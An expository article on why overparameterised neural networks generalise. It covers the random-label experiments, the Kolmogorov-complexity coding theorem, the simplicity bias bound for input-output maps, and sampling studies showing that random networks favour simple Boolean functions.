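# The bias of neural networks towards simple functions: the parameter-function map as an Occam prior

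## Why networks that can fit anything still predict well, and what "simple function" can mean

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Once these are fixed, the network turns any input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into an output, such as the label "frog". The parameter-function map takes each setting of the parameters to the function the network computes with that setting. Different settings often give the same function, and some functions come from vastly more settings than others. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) argued in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* that the functions produced by the most settings are simple, and that this bias is the basic reason neural networks predict well on data they weren't trained on.

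### Parameters, training and error

A network consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. The most common choice is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which turns a negative sum into zero and leaves a positive one unchanged. The weights and constants are the network's parameters. Random initialisation sets their starting values, usually by drawing them from a bell curve centred on zero.

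Training then changes the parameters. The standard method is stochastic gradient descent (SGD). It takes a small batch of examples with known correct labels and computes a loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from those labels. It then calculates which way to move each parameter to lower the loss, and moves each one a short step that way. A training run repeats this thousands of times, on one batch after another.

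Training error is the share of training examples that the trained network labels wrongly. Test error is the share it labels wrongly among examples from the same source that were not used in training. A network generalises well when its test error is low too. Interpolation means fitting every training example exactly, so the training error is zero.

Modern networks are usually overparameterised, which means they have more parameters than training examples, often many times more. Mingard, Rees and colleagues, in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), recall a quip that Enrico Fermi attributed to John von Neumann, that four parameters are enough to fit an elephant and a fifth will make it wiggle its trunk. The old worry is that a model with so much freedom can overfit: it fits the chance details of its training data along with the pattern, and its predictions get worse.

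Statistical learning theory makes this worry precise with theorems about capacity, which measures how flexibly a class of functions can fit arbitrary labels on a sample. The central result, as stated in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026), is that if a class has finite capacity, then on a large enough sample the training error of every function in the class is probably close to its true error. The lower the capacity, the stronger the guarantee. Large networks have so much capacity that the theorem gives no useful guarantee, yet they still generalise. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) traces this puzzle to work by Leo Breiman in 1995 and Peter Bartlett in 1998.

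### The random-label experiment

One obvious way for classical theory to explain why these networks predict well was to suppose that SGD, starting from ordinary random parameter values, reaches only a small part of the vast class of functions the architecture can express. The effective capacity would then be low despite the high nominal capacity, and the usual theorems would apply to the functions that training can reach.

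Zhang, Bengio and colleagues tested this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016). They trained several networks in the usual way on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 held out. Then they replaced every training label with one chosen at random and trained the same networks again with the same optimiser and settings. The table gives accuracies in per cent for runs without any of the usual measures against overfitting.

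| Network | Parameters | Real labels: training | Real labels: test | Random labels: training | Random labels: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 100.0 | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 100.0 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 1,735,178 | 100.0 | 52.39 | 100.0 | 10.48 |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1,209,866 | 100.0 | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |

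Guessing among ten classes gives 10% accuracy, so the networks trained on random labels had memorised their training set and predicted no better than chance. Random labels lengthened training by only a small constant factor. The networks still reached zero training error when random noise replaced the photographs. When Zhang and colleagues corrupted only a fraction of the labels, training error stayed at zero and test error climbed steadily with the fraction, towards 90%. The networks evidently learned whatever pattern was left and memorised the rest. On ImageNet, with more than a million images in a thousand categories, a larger network fitted 95.20% of the random labels without retuning.

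This result rules out low effective capacity as the explanation, by an argument that Sterkenburg and colleagues spell out. Suppose SGD could reach only a small class of functions. Training error and test error would then be close whatever the labels were. Random labels push the test error up to about 90%, so the training error should also have been about 90%, but it was zero. SGD must therefore be able to reach a large class of functions, and limited capacity cannot explain why the same networks succeed on the real labels.

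The same paper also found that the usual methods of regularisation made little difference to test accuracy. The small Inception network scored 89.05% on the test photographs with random cropping and a penalty on large weights, and 85.75% with neither. The paper then proved that a two-layer ReLU network with 2*n* + *d* weights can reproduce any labelling of *n* examples that have *d* numbers each. For the CIFAR-10 training set, with images cropped as in the experiment, that is about 102,000 weights, a small fraction of the number in these networks.

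None of this contradicts the classical theorems, which give conditions that guarantee good generalisation but don't rule it out when those conditions fail. The puzzle, which the random labels sharpened, is why such flexible models generalise at all. It also arises in other kinds of overparameterised model. Mingard and colleagues separate it from the question of how to make a network that already generalises do somewhat better. That question matters more to engineers, and choices of architecture, optimiser and data preparation can improve performance by many percentage points.

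### Seven bits

Much of the work on this puzzle uses Boolean functions, which take a string of *n* bits and return a single bit, because functions on photographs are far too numerous to count or compare. Valle Pérez and colleagues used *n* = 7 and a network with seven inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units each and one output, about 2,000 parameters in total. They checked that this network can express almost every function of seven bits.

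There are 2^7 = 128 possible inputs. Listing a function's output for each input, in a fixed order, gives a string of 128 bits that specifies the function. So there are 2^128 functions, roughly 3 × 10^38. If one of them is the target and the training set gives its outputs on 64 of the inputs, the other 64 outputs are still free, so 2^64 functions, about 1.8 × 10^19, agree with every training label.

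Picking one of these functions uniformly at random is no better than guessing. On any input outside the training set, exactly half of the fitting functions return 1 and half return 0, so the expected test error is 50%. Only about 83 million of the fitting functions, roughly one in 220 billion, make six mistakes or fewer on the 64 unseen inputs. More training data would not lower the expected error, because whatever the labels are, the functions that fit them split evenly on every remaining input.

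A learner that does better than chance must therefore favour some of the fitting functions over others. This preference is its inductive bias. Trained networks have one, and *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) describes it as a recurring finding that they do not behave like functions drawn uniformly from the class. No inductive bias is good for every target, since all learners perform equally well when averaged over all possible targets (the "no-free-lunch" theorems). We therefore need to know which functions networks favour and why these suit the data people give them in practice.

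### Prior and posterior

In Bayesian statistics, a prior is a probability distribution over hypotheses before any data are observed, and a posterior is that distribution updated on the data. The line of research that began with Valle Pérez and colleagues applies both terms to functions. The prior P(*f*) is the probability that a network with randomly drawn parameters computes the function *f*. This probability is a frequency, not a degree of belief, and one can estimate it by drawing parameters many times and counting how often the network computes *f*. It depends on the architecture and on the distribution from which the parameters are drawn.

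The prior of a very small network can be worked out by hand. A commenter on the explanatory essay *Parsing Chris Mingard on Neural Networks* did so for a single unit with two input bits, two weights and one added constant, which outputs 1 when its sum is positive. There are sixteen functions of two bits. If each of the three parameters is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1, the function that always returns 1 has probability 13/48. By symmetry, so does the function that always returns 0, and together these two take up more than half of the total. OR has probability 2/48 and AND only 1/48. A single unit cannot compute "exactly one of the two inputs is 1", so that function has probability 0. The prior is thus very uneven even before any training. A network with three parameters proves little about one with millions, but here the unevenness arises because a wide range of parameter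 values produces the constant functions, while AND requires a fairly precise relation among the three parameters.

When the data arrive, and the network has to fit all of them exactly, the posterior is easy to state. Let U be the set of functions that fit the training set. Every function outside U drops to probability zero, and each function inside it keeps its share:

P(*f* | training set) = P(*f*) / P(U), for *f* in U.

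Here P(U), the marginal likelihood, is the total prior probability of all functions that fit the training set. If one fitting function is a thousand times more probable than another under the prior, it is also a thousand times more probable under the posterior. A very slow procedure called guess and check samples exactly from this posterior by repeatedly choosing random parameters until the network fits the training set. Real networks are trained with SGD, and whether SGD finds functions in similar proportions is an empirical question. "Simplicity bias" can therefore mean a tendency of the parameter-function map to yield simple functions or a tendency of training to do so, and evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the other.

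### Two readings of "simple"

An Occam prior gives simpler functions more probability. It is named after Occam's razor, the maxim that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits. The maxim is vague unless "simplest" is clearly defined.

The most general definition uses Kolmogorov complexity, K(*f*), which is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes the function *f* on a fixed universal computer, meaning a machine that can run any program. A function of seven bits with no pattern in it has no description much shorter than its table of 128 outputs, so the program has to contain the table. Most functions are like this, because fewer than 2^118 programs are shorter than 118 bits, so fewer than one in a thousand of the 2^128 functions can have a program that short. No procedure can compute K in general, so experiments use computable stand-ins. K also depends on the choice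 of computer, up to an additive constant that hardly matters for very long strings but may matter a good deal for a table of 128 bits.

On one reading, a simple function is one that a short, general procedure can compute. In the essay *Deep learning as program synthesis* (January 2026), Zach Furman builds on this reading with the ambitious claim that deep learning succeeds because it in effect searches for compact algorithms that explain the data. Furman contrasts a network that has stored the answers to the sums in its training set with one that has found a method of adding. Both fit the training set, but only the second can also do new sums.

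On the other reading, a simple function is a smooth one, whose output rarely changes when the input changes slightly, which for a Boolean function means flipping one bit. The function that copies the first of its seven input bits is smooth, since flipping any of the other six leaves the output unchanged. For a function picked uniformly at random, each flip has an even chance of changing the output. *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions* (De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd, 2019) explicitly uses this meaning, defining simple functions as those insensitive to large changes in the input.

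Researchers should distinguish smoothness from low Kolmogorov complexity more carefully than they do. Sterkenburg and colleagues collect explanations of generalisation that all appeal to simplicity, and find that some authors mean smoothness and others low Kolmogorov complexity. The confusion arises partly because the properties overlap. According to De Palma and colleagues, every function that is insensitive to input changes in their sense also has low Kolmogorov complexity, but some functions with low Kolmogorov complexity are not insensitive in this way. Random networks would therefore tend to produce compressible functions even if they favoured smooth functions and had no separate bias towards short programs. Valle Pérez and colleagues found that several measures of complexity tracked the probability of a function in their experiments, including two based on sensitivity to input changes.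 They left open which measure best captures the regularity of the real world.

One commenter on *Parsing Chris Mingard on Neural Networks* called it extremely misleading to describe the evidence in terms of Kolmogorov complexity, because the measure used in the experiments detects only some of the ways a function can be compressed. Chris Mingard, whose work the essay explains, agreed that Kolmogorov complexity was not the best measure here, and said he had used the term because the theoretical bound behind the work is stated in terms of it. What "simple" means for a neural function is still unsettled. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) calls this the fundamental obstacle to making practical use of the idea, and proposes another measure, the degree of a polynomial that approximates the function.

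What a bias towards simple functions can explain depends on what "simple" means. A preference for smooth functions would explain why a network gives sensible answers on inputs close to its training examples. It would give much less reason to expect the network to extract a rule and apply it to inputs unlike any of those examples. A preference for short programs might give reason to expect that.

Telling the two preferences apart requires functions on which they conflict. The standard example is parity, the Boolean function that returns 1 when an odd number of input bits are 1. A program of a line or two computes parity for strings of any length, yet flipping any single bit of any input changes the output.

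## From Solomonoff and Levin to a bound for input-output maps, 1964 to 2018

The expectation that random sampling will favour simple outcomes comes from algorithmic information theory, which studies how short a description an individual string of bits can have. Scholarpedia's *Algorithmic information theory* compares two strings of 64 bits. One has the short description "32 repetitions of '01'". The other looks like a record of coin tosses and presumably has no description shorter than itself. Kolmogorov complexity quantifies this difference for any string, including a Boolean function's table of outputs.

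### Random programs

In work published in 1964, Ray Solomonoff considered what a universal computer would output if a coin toss decided each bit of its program. A program of *l* bits then has probability 2^(−*l*). No program may be the beginning of another, which keeps these probabilities from adding up to more than 1. The universal prior of a string *x* is the total probability of all programs that output *x*. The shortest of them has K(*x*) bits by definition, so the universal prior of *x* is at least 2^(−K(*x*)).

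It might be much larger, since a string can have an enormous number of longer programs. Leonid Levin proved in 1974 that these add at most a constant factor. Together the two halves make up the coding theorem:

2^(−K(*x*)) ≤ P(*x*) ≤ 2^(−K(*x*) + O(1))

The O(1) term is a constant that does not depend on *x*. Up to that constant, each extra bit of complexity halves the probability, so a string with a complexity of 50 bits is about 2^50 times as probable as one with a complexity of 100 bits.

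Most maps in science and engineering do not run programs. Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, wanted a version of the theorem for maps such as the one from an RNA sequence to the shape into which the molecule folds. They faced three obstacles. K is uncomputable, the sizes of the constants are unknown, and much of the theory relies on a universal computer's ability to run any program, which an ordinary map lacks.

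### The same idea for an ordinary map

Suppose a program is given the number *n* and a map that turns any string of *n* bits into some output, and that neither counts toward the program's length. The program can compute the output for each of the 2^*n* inputs and count how often each output occurs. Dividing the counts by 2^*n* gives the probability P(*x*) of every output *x* when the input is random. The instructions for this are short, and their length does not depend on *x*.

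These programs may take an extremely long time to run. For the seven-bit network, with 32 bits for each of its 2,000 or so parameters, the program has to go through 2^64,000 settings. This does not affect Kolmogorov complexity, which measures only a program's length, not its running time.

Once the program has the list of probabilities, it can give each output a code word, a string of bits that identifies that output and no other. Dingle and colleagues use Shannon–Fano–Elias coding, which in effect divides the line from 0 to 1 into intervals, one of length P(*x*) for each output *x*. The code word for *x* is a point in its interval, written as a binary fraction. Specifying a point in a longer interval takes fewer digits, so likely outputs have short code words. For an output *x*, 1 − log2 P(*x*) digits are enough, with −log2 P(*x*) rounded up to a whole number.

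Suppose an output has probability 2^(−20), or about one in a million. Its stretch has length 2^(−20), and binary fractions with 21 digits lie half that distance apart, so at least one of them falls inside the stretch. Those 21 bits, together with the fixed instructions for making the list and reading the code, fully describe the output, so its complexity is at most 21 bits plus a constant. Counting gives nearly the same figure. Probabilities add up to 1, so at most 2^20 outputs can be at least this likely, and 20 bits are enough to number them.

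Write K(*x* | map, *n*) for the length of the shortest program that outputs *x* when the map and *n* come free. The argument shows that K(*x* | map, *n*) is at most 1 − log2 P(*x*) + O(1). Rearranging gives

P(*x*) ≤ 2^(−K(*x* | map, *n*) + O(1))

An output with no short description therefore can't be likely. The lower bound in the coding theorem has no counterpart here. A universal computer gives a simple string a high probability because it can run the short program that produces the string, but an ordinary map may have no input equivalent to that program.

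### The simplicity bias bound and its conditions

As it stands, the result is hard to use. K(*x* | map, *n*) depends on the map, and an elaborate output might be simple relative to a map that has this output built in. Dingle and colleagues therefore consider only maps that are themselves simple. If describing the map and *n* takes far fewer bits than describing a typical output, having them free saves little, and K(*x* | map, *n*) is close to K(*x*). They then replace K with K̃, a computable stand-in based on data compression, and arrive at the simplicity bias bound:

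P(*x*) ≲ 2^(−*a*K̃(*x*) − *b*)

The constants *a* and *b* depend on the map but not on *x*. Valle Pérez and colleagues write +*b*, which only reverses the sign of the constant. Dingle and colleagues call the formula an ansatz, a form they assume and then test, and don't claim to have proved it for any particular map.

They estimate the slope *a* by requiring the bound to be about 1/N for the most complex output, where N is the number of possible outputs. This makes *a* roughly log2 N divided by the largest value of K̃. They set *b* to zero by default, and a modest number of samples can improve this estimate.

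Valle Pérez and colleagues checked all five of the bound's conditions for the parameter-function map, whose inputs are parameter settings and whose outputs are functions.

- The map must be simple compared with its typical outputs. To describe the map of a neural network, a program has to read the parameters, put them into the architecture and evaluate the network on every input. The length of this description grows only with the logarithm of the number of input bits, while the table of a typical Boolean function doubles in length with each extra input bit.
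- There must be many more inputs than outputs, so that some outputs can have many more inputs than others. An overparameterised network easily meets this condition.
- The number of outputs must be large, because the pattern is unclear in very small systems. There are 2^128 functions of seven bits.
- The map must be nonlinear, since a linear map gives the same probability to every output it can produce. Neural networks are nonlinear.
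- The map must not produce mainly pseudorandom outputs, such as the digits of π. These have short programs but look patternless to a compression method, so K̃ would badly overestimate their complexity.

Valle Pérez and colleagues regard the last condition as the least understood. Their main evidence that networks meet it is that they found no function with both high probability and high K̃.

### Counting phrases

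Most of these experiments use Lempel-Ziv complexity as the stand-in, based on a method that Abraham Lempel and Jacob Ziv published in 1976. The method reads a string from left to right and cuts it into phrases, ending each phrase as soon as it is a sequence that has not occurred earlier in the string. An earlier occurrence counts even if it overlaps the phrase. Repetitive strings have few phrases because long stretches copy what came before.

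The string 0001101001000101, for example, splits into

0 | 001 | 10 | 100 | 1000 | 101

which is six phrases, the last of them cut short by the end of the string. The alternating string 0101010101010101 splits into 0, then 1, then everything else, so it has three.

Dingle and colleagues count the phrases in the string read forwards and backwards, average the two counts and multiply by log2 of the string's length. The exceptions are strings of all zeros or all ones, which score just log2 of the length. For 16-bit strings, log2 of the length is 4, so a string of sixteen zeros scores 4, the alternating string scores 12 and the irregular string scores 24. Writing out the irregular string would take only 16 bits, so these scores are not literal program lengths for short strings. The constant *a* corrects for the difference in scale.

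Parity shows what the measure can miss. List the sixteen inputs of four bits in the usual order, from 0000 to 1111, and parity has the outputs 0110100110010110. This string splits into

0 | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1100 | 1011 | 0

and again into seven phrases when read backwards, for a score of 28. Despite its short program, parity scores higher than the irregular string. The measure does better on longer tables. With a fifth input bit, the table doubles to 32 bits but the count rises only to nine, because the later phrases copy longer stretches. Lempel-Ziv complexity detects repetition, and a short program can produce a table with little of it.

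The score also depends on the order of the inputs, which, as Valle Pérez and colleagues point out, is not a feature of the function itself. The theory does not require this particular measure, and Dingle and colleagues report that other measures gave the same main results.

### Tests on RNA and other maps

An RNA molecule is a chain of nucleotides, which come in four kinds. It folds when some nucleotides bond with others, and the pattern of bonds is its secondary structure. A chain of 55 nucleotides has about 1.3 × 10^33 possible sequences and about 10^13 possible structures. Dingle and colleagues used standard folding software to find the structures of 20,000 random sequences. They wrote each structure as a 110-bit string and computed the string's Lempel-Ziv complexity. The system was too large for them to find a structure's probability by counting, so they estimated it with a separate sampling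 method.

More complex structures had lower probabilities, and the predicted line ran close to the upper edge of the points. The slope came from estimates of the number of structures and of the largest complexity, and only *b* required data on probabilities.

They ran similar tests on other maps. One was a model of a biological clock, with 15 parameters that each took one of eight values. The output recorded whether a chemical's concentration was rising or falling at each of 50 moments. Another was a model of financial trading, in which random shocks move a price away from its average and the price then drifts back. A third, L-systems, turns short strings of symbols into drawings of branching plants. The final two rows of the table come from a map that multiplies a string of 32 bits by a fixed matrix and outputs a 0 for each negative result and a 1 otherwise.

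| Map | Share of outputs that take up half the inputs | Slope *a* | Constant *b* | Are likely outputs simple? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNA folding | under 0.1% | 0.32 | 3.2 | Yes |
| Biological clock | 2% | 0.31 | 1.0 | Yes |
| Financial trading | 0.6% | 0.60 | −4.38 | Yes |
| Plant drawings | 3% | 0.13 | 2.41 | Yes |
| Random matrix | under 0.1% | none | none | No |
| Simple matrix | under 0.1% | fitted to the data | fitted to the data | Yes |

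Half of the inputs to the random matrix map to fewer than one in a thousand of its outputs, so it is as heavily biased as RNA folding, but its likely outputs are no simpler than its unlikely ones. Each of the matrix's 1,024 entries is +1 or −1 at random, so describing the map takes about 1,024 bits. That is far more than the 32 bits of an output, which violates the first condition. Dingle and colleagues then built matrices in which each row is the previous row shifted by one place. The preference for simple outputs appeared only when the first row was very simple.

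A layer of a neural network also multiplies its input by a matrix and applies a nonlinear step, but random weights do not spoil the bias in the same way, because they are part of the input to the parameter-function map. Only the architecture, which is usually simple, counts towards the complexity of the map.

Researchers have since found the pattern in many more systems, including protein structures, finite state machines and dynamical systems (*Bounding phenotype transition probabilities via conditional complexity*, 2025). There is still no general rule for predicting which maps will show it (*Exploring Simplicity Bias in 1D Dynamical Systems*, 2024).

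### Simple outputs that rarely occur

In all these maps, random inputs produce many simple outputs far less often than the bound allows. Dingle, Valle Pérez and Louis (2019), in *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs*, give an example from RNA chains of 15 nucleotides. Two symmetrical structures have the same estimated complexity, 21.4 bits, but one is about 560 times as probable as the other. The rare structure contains several isolated bonds, which are physically hard to form. Only specially ordered sequences fold into it, and these are unusually simple, with an estimated complexity of at most 8.6 bits.

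The link between rare outputs and simple inputs is general. One can describe any input by giving its output and its position in the list of inputs that lead to that output. If the output is simple and the list is short, the description is short, so the input must be simple too.

Simple inputs are rare, however, because only about one string in 2^Δ has a description Δ bits shorter than itself. The outputs whose probability is at least Δ bits below the bound therefore have a combined probability of at most about 2^(1−Δ), again up to a constant. With Δ = 10, for example, outputs at least about a thousand times less probable than the bound have a combined probability of at most about one in 500. A randomly drawn output will thus usually have a probability near the bound, but a particular simple output may still be far below it.

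For neural networks, this leaves both readings of "simple" open. The formal result shows only that high-probability functions have short programs. It would still hold if random networks produced smooth functions and almost never produced parity, which also has a short program, or even if they could express only constant functions. To show that networks resemble the universal prior, one would also need a lower bound guaranteeing every function with a short program a reasonable share of the parameter settings.

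### How much follows for neural networks

Valle Pérez and colleagues state that the argument does not prove that any map is biased. If there is a bias, it should follow the bound. The five conditions don't guarantee a bias either. For example, a map could keep the first half of a long input, discard the rest, and flip the third bit whenever the first two are both 1. This map is simple and nonlinear, it has many more inputs than outputs, and its typical outputs are not pseudorandom, but all its outputs are equally likely. We therefore need experiments, or a separate argument about networks, to find out whether a network's prior over functions is uneven.

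The constants are a more serious problem for small networks. Suppose that the description of the network and the instructions for decoding take 1,000 bits, or 125 characters of computer code. A function of seven bits has a complexity of at most about 128 bits, the length of its table. With the 1,000 bits included, the rigorous upper bound on the probability of every such function is at least 2^800, which is no restriction because no probability can exceed 1. Dingle and colleagues conjecture that their results still hold approximately far outside the range in which anyone can prove them. The formula with fitted constants may therefore describe small networks well, as the experiments of Valle Pérez and colleagues suggest, but the theorem does not imply this.

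The derivation assumes a finite list of inputs, whereas a network's parameters are continuous, but this is less of an obstacle because computers store parameters with limited precision. Valle Pérez and colleagues also note that one can always round the parameters to a grid. The inputs don't all have to be equally likely. Any distribution with a short description works, including the normal distribution, because the program can weight each input by its probability when it makes its list.

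### Whether the argument is specific to networks

Joar Skalse, who had taken part in this research, recommended it in a 2020 post, *Why Neural Networks Generalise, and Why They Are (Kind of) Bayesian*. Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on AI alignment research, replied that he found the part about Kolmogorov complexity unconvincing. He restated the argument without that term. A probable function gets a short code word, so it has a short program. Short programs have more weight in a prior over all possible programs, so we should expect probable functions to generalise well. Shah thought the argument wasn't compelling in this form and would apply to "literally any machine learning algorithm".

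Skalse answered that the argument, though general, does not apply to every learning algorithm. It requires a model with many more parameter settings than functions, and a map that is simple compared with those functions and biased in some direction. Skalse also saw some advantage in the generality. In both neural networks and random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees, test error can rise as the model grows and then fall again, which suggests a common cause.

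But Skalse conceded that the bound doesn't capture the mechanism, because it applies equally to every neural architecture, although architectures clearly differ in which functions they favour. Skalse saw it as a formal statement of the intuition that if a function takes up a large part of parameter space, many details of the parameters must be redundant, so a compressed description should exist. Shah still wouldn't have found this persuasive without the evidence, but agreed that the evidence suggested it was probably mostly correct.

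I think Shah's objection is largely right about the theorem. The short description of a likely function comes from that function's probability, and the same construction works for any map. The most important of Skalse's three requirements is that the map is biased, and the theorem can't establish that.

Another commenter under the post gave a more concrete account of where the bias might come from. Each weight in a network affects the outputs for many inputs at once and tends to push them in the same direction, whereas a uniformly random function sets each output by a separate coin toss. For example, suppose a single unit with seven input bits and no added constant returns 1 when its weighted sum is positive. If all seven weights are positive, it returns 1 for every input except 0000000. With weights drawn symmetrically around zero, that happens with probability 1/128. A function drawn uniformly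 from all functions of seven bits would be the same function with probability 2^(−128). The commenter concluded that much of the apparent preference for simplicity comes from treating inputs as points in a space, where nearby points get similar treatment. Many other statistical methods do the same. Skalse accepted the description but did not see it as an objection.

On this account, the network favours functions that respect distances between inputs, a preference much closer to smoothness than to short programs. Skalse agreed elsewhere in the discussion that some functions with short programs take up little of parameter space, such as the function that copies a string of bits unchanged. According to Skalse, a fully connected network that has learned to copy only odd numbers will not reliably copy even ones, because it has no compact way to represent the rule that each output bit equals the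 corresponding input bit.

Fink (2026), in *Why AI works*, derives an exponential bias towards simple functions from the repeated application of logical rules in an architecture where every unit connects to every other. Such a result would explain why the map is biased, which the bound does not.

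## Random networks sampled and counted, 2018 to 2019

The bound predicts which functions a network is biased towards, if it is biased at all. To test whether such a bias exists, Valle Pérez and colleagues drew a small network's parameters at random billions of times and counted how often each function appeared. Two theorems soon followed, one on how unevenly random networks divide their inputs between the two outputs, and the other on how many input bits must change before the output changes.

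### Ten billion draws

Write *f*_θ for the function a network computes with parameter setting θ, Θ for the set of all settings, and F for the set of functions the network can express. Formally, the parameter-function map is then:

M: Θ → F, M(θ) = *f*_θ

A function here is a list of outputs on a fixed, finite set of inputs. Two settings give the same function if the outputs agree on every input in the set, even if the numbers inside the network differ. In this notation, the prior over functions for a random θ is:

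P(*f*) = probability that M(θ) = *f*

To estimate these probabilities for the seven-bit network, Valle Pérez and colleagues drew its parameters 10^10 times from one distribution and 10^7 times from each of several others. The distributions were normal or uniform, with various widths. Each draw gave a table of 128 outputs, and they counted how often each table occurred. The choice of distribution made very little difference.

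Some functions came up repeatedly in the ten billion draws. If all 2^128 functions were equally likely, the chance that at least two draws gave the same function would be about 1.5 × 10^(−19).

### How far Zipf's law reaches

When Valle Pérez and colleagues ranked the functions from most to least frequent, the frequency fell roughly in inverse proportion to the rank. This pattern is Zipf's law, familiar from word counts, where the second most common word in a text occurs about half as often as the most common one. The probabilities of all 2^128 functions must add up to 1, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … over N terms is close to ln N. The function of rank *r* should therefore have probability

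P(*r*) = 1/(*r* ln 2^128)

The formula has no adjustable parameter, since the number of functions fixes the constant, and it matched the measured curve well.

The natural logarithm of 2^128 is about 88.7, so the formula gives the top function a probability of 1/88.7, or 1.1%. A uniform choice would give it 2^(−128), about 3 × 10^(−39). The last function in the ranking is 2^128 times less likely than the first, hence the paper's estimate that P(*f*) ranges over 39 orders of magnitude. The formula also gives half of the total probability to the top 2^64 functions, or one in every 1.8 × 10^19.

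The draws measure only eight or nine orders of magnitude of this range. The other thirty come from extending the line to functions that did not appear in the sample. A function with a probability far below 10^(−10) will probably not appear in 10^10 draws, and if it appears once, its measured frequency of 10^(−10) is much too high. According to the formula, probabilities fall to that level at a rank of about 110 million. If the formula is right, almost four fifths of the draws gave functions too rare for the sample to measure.

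Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019), in *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy*, tried the same kind of extension on a perceptron, a single unit with no hidden layers, for which the number of functions is known. From 10^8 draws with seven inputs, they fitted a slightly flatter line and extended it until the probabilities added up to 1. This predicted 7.63 billion different functions, 91% of the true number. The result is encouraging, but the extension covered fewer than four orders of magnitude in rank, compared with thirty for the larger network. With five inputs, where they could find every function, the rarest ones departed from the line.

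The fit is also doubtful at the top of the ranking. Yang and Salman (2019), in *A Fine-Grained Spectral Perspective on Neural Networks*, repeated the experiment with 10,000 draws, writing the input bits as −1 and 1, and one function accounted for more than 10% of the draws. Mingard and colleagues likewise describe the Zipf pattern as holding at larger ranks. The 1.1% implied by the formula may therefore be well below the top function's real frequency.

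Yang and Salman also explained why one function dominates. In the limit of very wide layers, and with the variances they chose, a constant shared by all 128 inputs accounts for more than 80% of the variance of the network's raw output. A typical random ReLU network is therefore almost constant even before a cut-off at zero turns its output into a bit. When they replaced ReLU with an S-shaped nonlinear function and drew larger weights, no function appeared twice, so the unevenness is not universal. Mingard, Rees and colleagues later used a similar change to vary its strength in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023).

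### Five measures that mostly agree

To see whether the frequent functions were simple, Valle Pérez and colleagues plotted probability against Lempel-Ziv complexity for 10^8 draws, leaving out functions that appeared only once. Every function with a high probability had a low complexity, as the bound predicts. They then tried four other measures:

- The entropy of the output table, which depends only on the share *p* of inputs that give 1. It equals −*p* log2 *p* − (1 − *p*) log2(1 − *p*), which is 0 for a constant function and 1 when the outputs split evenly.
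- The number of operations in a short formula for the function. An algorithm looked for a small formula in disjunctive normal form (DNF), meaning an OR of ANDs of input bits or their negations.
- "Generalization complexity", which adds the share of pairs of inputs one flip apart that have different outputs to the same share for pairs two flips apart.
- The critical sample ratio, which for Boolean functions is the share of inputs that have at least one neighbour, one flip away, with a different output.

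The plots looked much the same for every complexity measure, and the measures correlated with each other, so the result does not depend on a quirk of Lempel-Ziv complexity. However, this does not show which kind of simplicity the network favours. The table gives the scores of four functions of seven bits that all have very short programs.

| Function | Inputs that give 1 | Lempel-Ziv complexity | ANDs and ORs in shortest DNF | Single-bit flips that change the output | Critical sample ratio |
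|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0 of 128 | 7 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| OR of all seven bits | 127 of 128 | 17.5 | 6 | 1.6% | 6.25% |
| Copy the first bit | 64 of 128 | 21 | 0 | 14.3% | 100% |
| Parity | 64 of 128 | 91 | 447 | 100% | 100% |

The constant function is the simplest on all five measures. Parity is complex on all of them, although a chain of six "exclusive or" operations computes it. Its DNF is long because it needs a separate AND for each of the 64 inputs that give 1. Since none of the measures reflects how simply parity can be computed, we would expect them to correlate with probability in a network that favours smooth functions, whether or not it also favours short programs.

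Valle Pérez and colleagues had some evidence that entropy alone does not explain the bias. They trained a slightly smaller network on target functions that all gave 1 on exactly half of the inputs and so had the same entropy. Test error still varied considerably, and it rose with both Lempel-Ziv complexity and generalization complexity. The networks also beat guessing on some targets with the highest possible Lempel-Ziv complexity, though not on truly random ones. Valle Pérez and colleagues concluded that the bias follows some property of the functions more closely than Lempel-Ziv complexity does. That property could be program length, but they had chosen these targets by drawing random networks, so the targets were also likely to be smoother than a random function.

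### A thousand photographs

Counting how often each function appears does not work for larger networks. Valle Pérez and colleagues used a four-layer convolutional network, a type designed for images, to sort 1,000 random CIFAR-10 photographs into two classes. Each function was a labelling of these photographs. There are 2^1000 possible labellings, so even a very uneven prior may produce few exact repeats.

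They therefore approximated the probabilities. Each unit in a wide layer adds up many independent random contributions, and such sums follow a bell curve. As the layers become infinitely wide, the raw outputs on any fixed set of inputs follow a joint normal distribution, and a formula gives the correlation between the outputs for each pair of inputs. Such a random function is called a Gaussian process. To check the approximation, they drew the parameters of a fully connected network 10^7 times and recorded the labels it gave to ten images of handwritten digits. The frequencies matched those from the corresponding Gaussian process very closely. For 1,000 photographs, they needed a further approximation to get from raw outputs to labels.

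Valle Pérez and colleagues then drew 250 random settings of the convolutional network and compared the probability of each labelling with the network's critical sample ratio on the photographs. The two correlated closely, with more probable labellings having lower ratios. They took this as a sign that the bias towards simplicity extends to realistic networks.

Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues introduced the critical sample ratio in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017) to measure how densely a network's decision boundaries, where its label changes, run through the data. They call an image critical if changing each pixel value by at most a fixed amount *r* can change the network's label. To search for such a change, they repeatedly move the image in a direction that should alter the output, with some added noise. The ratio is the share of images for which the search succeeds.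 They found many more critical images for networks trained on noise than for networks trained on real data.

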